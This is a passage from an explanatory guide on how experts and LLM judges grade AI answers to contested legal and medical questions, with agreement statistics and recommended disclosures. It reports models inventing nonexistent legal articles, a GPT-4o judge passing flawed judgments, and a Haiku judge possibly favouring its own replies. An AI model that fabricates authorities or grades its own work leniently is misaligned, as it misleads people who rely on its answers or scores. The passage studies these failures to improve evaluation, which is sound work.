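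PRBench reports separate figures for agreement on its criteria and agreement on whether replies met them. Independent experts, who had to justify their answers in writing, judged 93.9% of the criteria accurate, relevant and well constructed. When two experts graded replies from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the criteria on 101 tasks, their kappa was 0.589. The best LLM judge, GPT-4.1, had an average kappa of 0.605 with the two experts, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 0.535. The figures combine law and finance, so agreement on law alone could differ.

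Akyürek and colleagues modelled their scoring on OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 marks that 186 physicians had given for 34 of the more general criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and nearly all cases had only two graders. Since 77% of the marks were "met", they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. The kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, well below PRBench's. The two tests use different criteria, so this doesn't show that lawyers agree with one another more than doctors do.

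HealthBench's automatic grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, about the same as the physicians had with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 responses and got 0.707, which suggests the grader is stable. These scores mean that replacing one physician with the model changes the marks about as much as replacing her with another physician would, but they don't show that either the model or the physician is right on a contested criterion.

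### When an LLM judge and the examiners part ways

A grader that agrees with experts on short, specific criteria may do much worse on a whole legal argument. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on an unfamiliar case. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

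The official examining committee marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, using criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

| Author of the judgment | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions (out of 30), committee | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
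| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

All three judgments failed by the committee's marks but passed comfortably by GPT-4o's. The committee's best and worst judgments were 29 points apart in its own marking and only three points apart in GPT-4o's. The two sets of marks were much closer on style and language, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 points out of 10 and GPT-4o gave 8 to each. The judgments looked professional enough to make a favourable first impression even on the committee, but on closer reading its members found articles of law that did not exist and reasoning that contradicted itself.

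Most of these faults don't involve legal theory. Checking a database, for example, would have caught the invented articles. The study used only three exam scripts, one judge model and one prompt, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the results show how badly an LLM judge can fail but not how often current ones do. The examiners probably knew they were marking AI answers, since the models took the exam after the human candidates had finished.

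The examiners' comments need checking too. Karp and colleagues report that the committee faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case required three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. Unless the paper misreported them, at least one of these comments must be wrong. Readers can spot the conflict only because the paper gives the examiners' reasons along with the marks.

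Other evidence is more favourable to LLM judges. In the Colombian study, an LLM judge and blind human experts both ranked 15 models in nearly the same order as the study's main measure of correctness, with rank correlations above 0.88. But rankings can match even when scores are far apart. If a judge added 50 points to every model's correct score, it would rank the models perfectly but could pass some that should fail. A builder comparing models may be able to rely on such a judge, but a buyer deciding whether any model is good enough needs accurate scores.

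An LLM judge can also score the same text differently from one run to the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that this variation made scores almost arbitrary in the worst case. Running the judge several times reveals this inconsistency, but not errors it makes every time.

### "Answered" or "answered and strengthened"

An overall agreement rate can hide which types of claim graders disagree on. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot from November, gave models reference material covering only some parts of a three-part question. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. If the material covers only the first two parts, the model should answer those and make no claim about the third.

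Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each part. Mohammadi marked samples of 30 parts by hand without seeing the model's verdicts.

| Round | Rubric | Parts on which they agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No separate verdict for a correct answer with an unsupported claim added | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | That verdict included | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Clearer rules on what counts as an added claim | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
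| 3, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | The same | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Mohammadi and the judge could easily tell whether the model had answered, but found it much harder to tell whether the answer went beyond the material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". A legal model does the same thing when it turns "four of six courts accept a text message" into "a text message counts", so a builder should expect her graders to have similar trouble spotting false certainty.

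The samples are tiny and come from different sets of replies. The fall from 28 to 18 is probably too large to be chance, but the later differences could be chance. Mohammadi also wrote the rubric and was the only human marker.

Replacing the judge changed the comparison between models. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku handled 54% of parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%, under a prompt that did not tell them to stay within the material. With Sonnet judging the same replies, the figures were 30% and 32%. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it also gave both models higher scores than Sonnet did, and Mohammadi notes that the data cannot separate self-preference from general leniency. A buyer who saw only the first pair of figures would have thought Haiku was better.

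### Careless grading, a poor rubric or a contested item

Low agreement has several possible causes, and the builder should respond differently to each. If a grader missed a sentence, the builder should correct the mark. If two graders understood "addresses the notice period" differently, she should rewrite the criterion. If they understood it the same way and disagree about the law, she should keep both marks. She cannot tell which of these happened from a kappa of 0.45, but she often can from regrading and the graders' written reasons.

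1. After a few weeks, give each grader some of her earlier items again, mixed with new ones and without her earlier marks. Let her tick every mark she finds reasonable.
2. Ask her to write how she understood the criterion, what facts she assumed, and which passage or authority decided the mark.
3. Have someone who graded none of the items sort the reasons without knowing who wrote them.
4. Correct the rubric or add the missing facts, and have fresh graders mark the items.
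5. Show any graders who still disagree each other's reasons, and ask once more.

| What the builder finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A grader reverses her mark and names something she overlooked | Careless grading | Correct the mark and check more of her work |
| Graders repeat their own marks but understood the criterion differently | Poor rubric | Rewrite the criterion and regrade |
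| Graders assumed different places, dates or facts | Missing context | Add the context and regrade |
| Graders agree on the criterion and the facts but weigh the authorities differently, even after reading each other's reasons | Contested item | Keep both marks and the reasons |
| A grader ticks both marks on both occasions | More than one reasonable mark | Record the response set |

The set of allowed responses matters here because forcing a choice can make a thoughtful grader look careless. If each of the 60 undecided lawyers in the earlier example has an 80% chance of picking "no" each time she sees the reply, she will give different marks on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). About 19 of the 100 lawyers would then appear to have changed their minds, although none had been careless or changed her view.

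Mohammadi tried a simple version of this sorting by re-reading the 22 disagreements with the judge, Haiku, from the second and third rounds. Sixteen were mistakes by Mohammadi or the judge, and six were borderline. Someone else might have sorted them differently, since Mohammadi was deciding whether their own judgments had been wrong.

The HealthBench marks suggest that missing context deserves attention first. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but in 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where a separate group of physicians had found no uncertainty. One possible reason is that physicians who are unsure of the right treatment can still agree on whether a reply admits the uncertainty. The same may be true of lawyers who grade how a reply describes a dispute.

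However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained. Removing harsh or lenient graders would not help much. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the marks of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They could not estimate how much of the remaining variation came from individual physicians grading inconsistently, because no physician had graded the same case twice. It could be a lot, since in one study they cite, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

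### What to disclose

A buyer cannot interpret a score on contested questions without knowing how the builder produced it. The entries below describe an invented test of 100 legal questions, with the same results as the earlier example for scoring rules.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of contested items | 30 of 100 questions, classified before any model answered |
| Who graded | Six commercial lawyers and three academics in England; four favour a statute's wording and five its purpose |
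| How they graded | Blind to the model and to each other's marks, with written reasons, and free to accept more than one mark |
| Agreement for each type of claim | Kappa of 0.93 on whether cases exist, 0.71 on what they held, and 0.38 on how they apply to new facts |
| Consistency on regrading | Graders repeated 91% of their own marks after three weeks |
| Use of LLM judges | Two judges from different companies, with their versions, prompts and agreement with the lawyers on each type of claim |
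| Results under more than one scoring rule | 90% without contested questions, 78% against the majority view, 93% if any defensible answer counts |
| Changes to the rubric | One criterion rewritten after a pilot, and all items regraded |

Mohammadi recommends repeating the hand check after every change of rubric or judge, because an agreement rate measured under one rubric isn't evidence of agreement under the next. The builder should also release the individual marks and reasons, with the graders' names removed. Someone who thinks the panel had too many purpose graders could then reweight the marks and see whether the ranking of the models changes.
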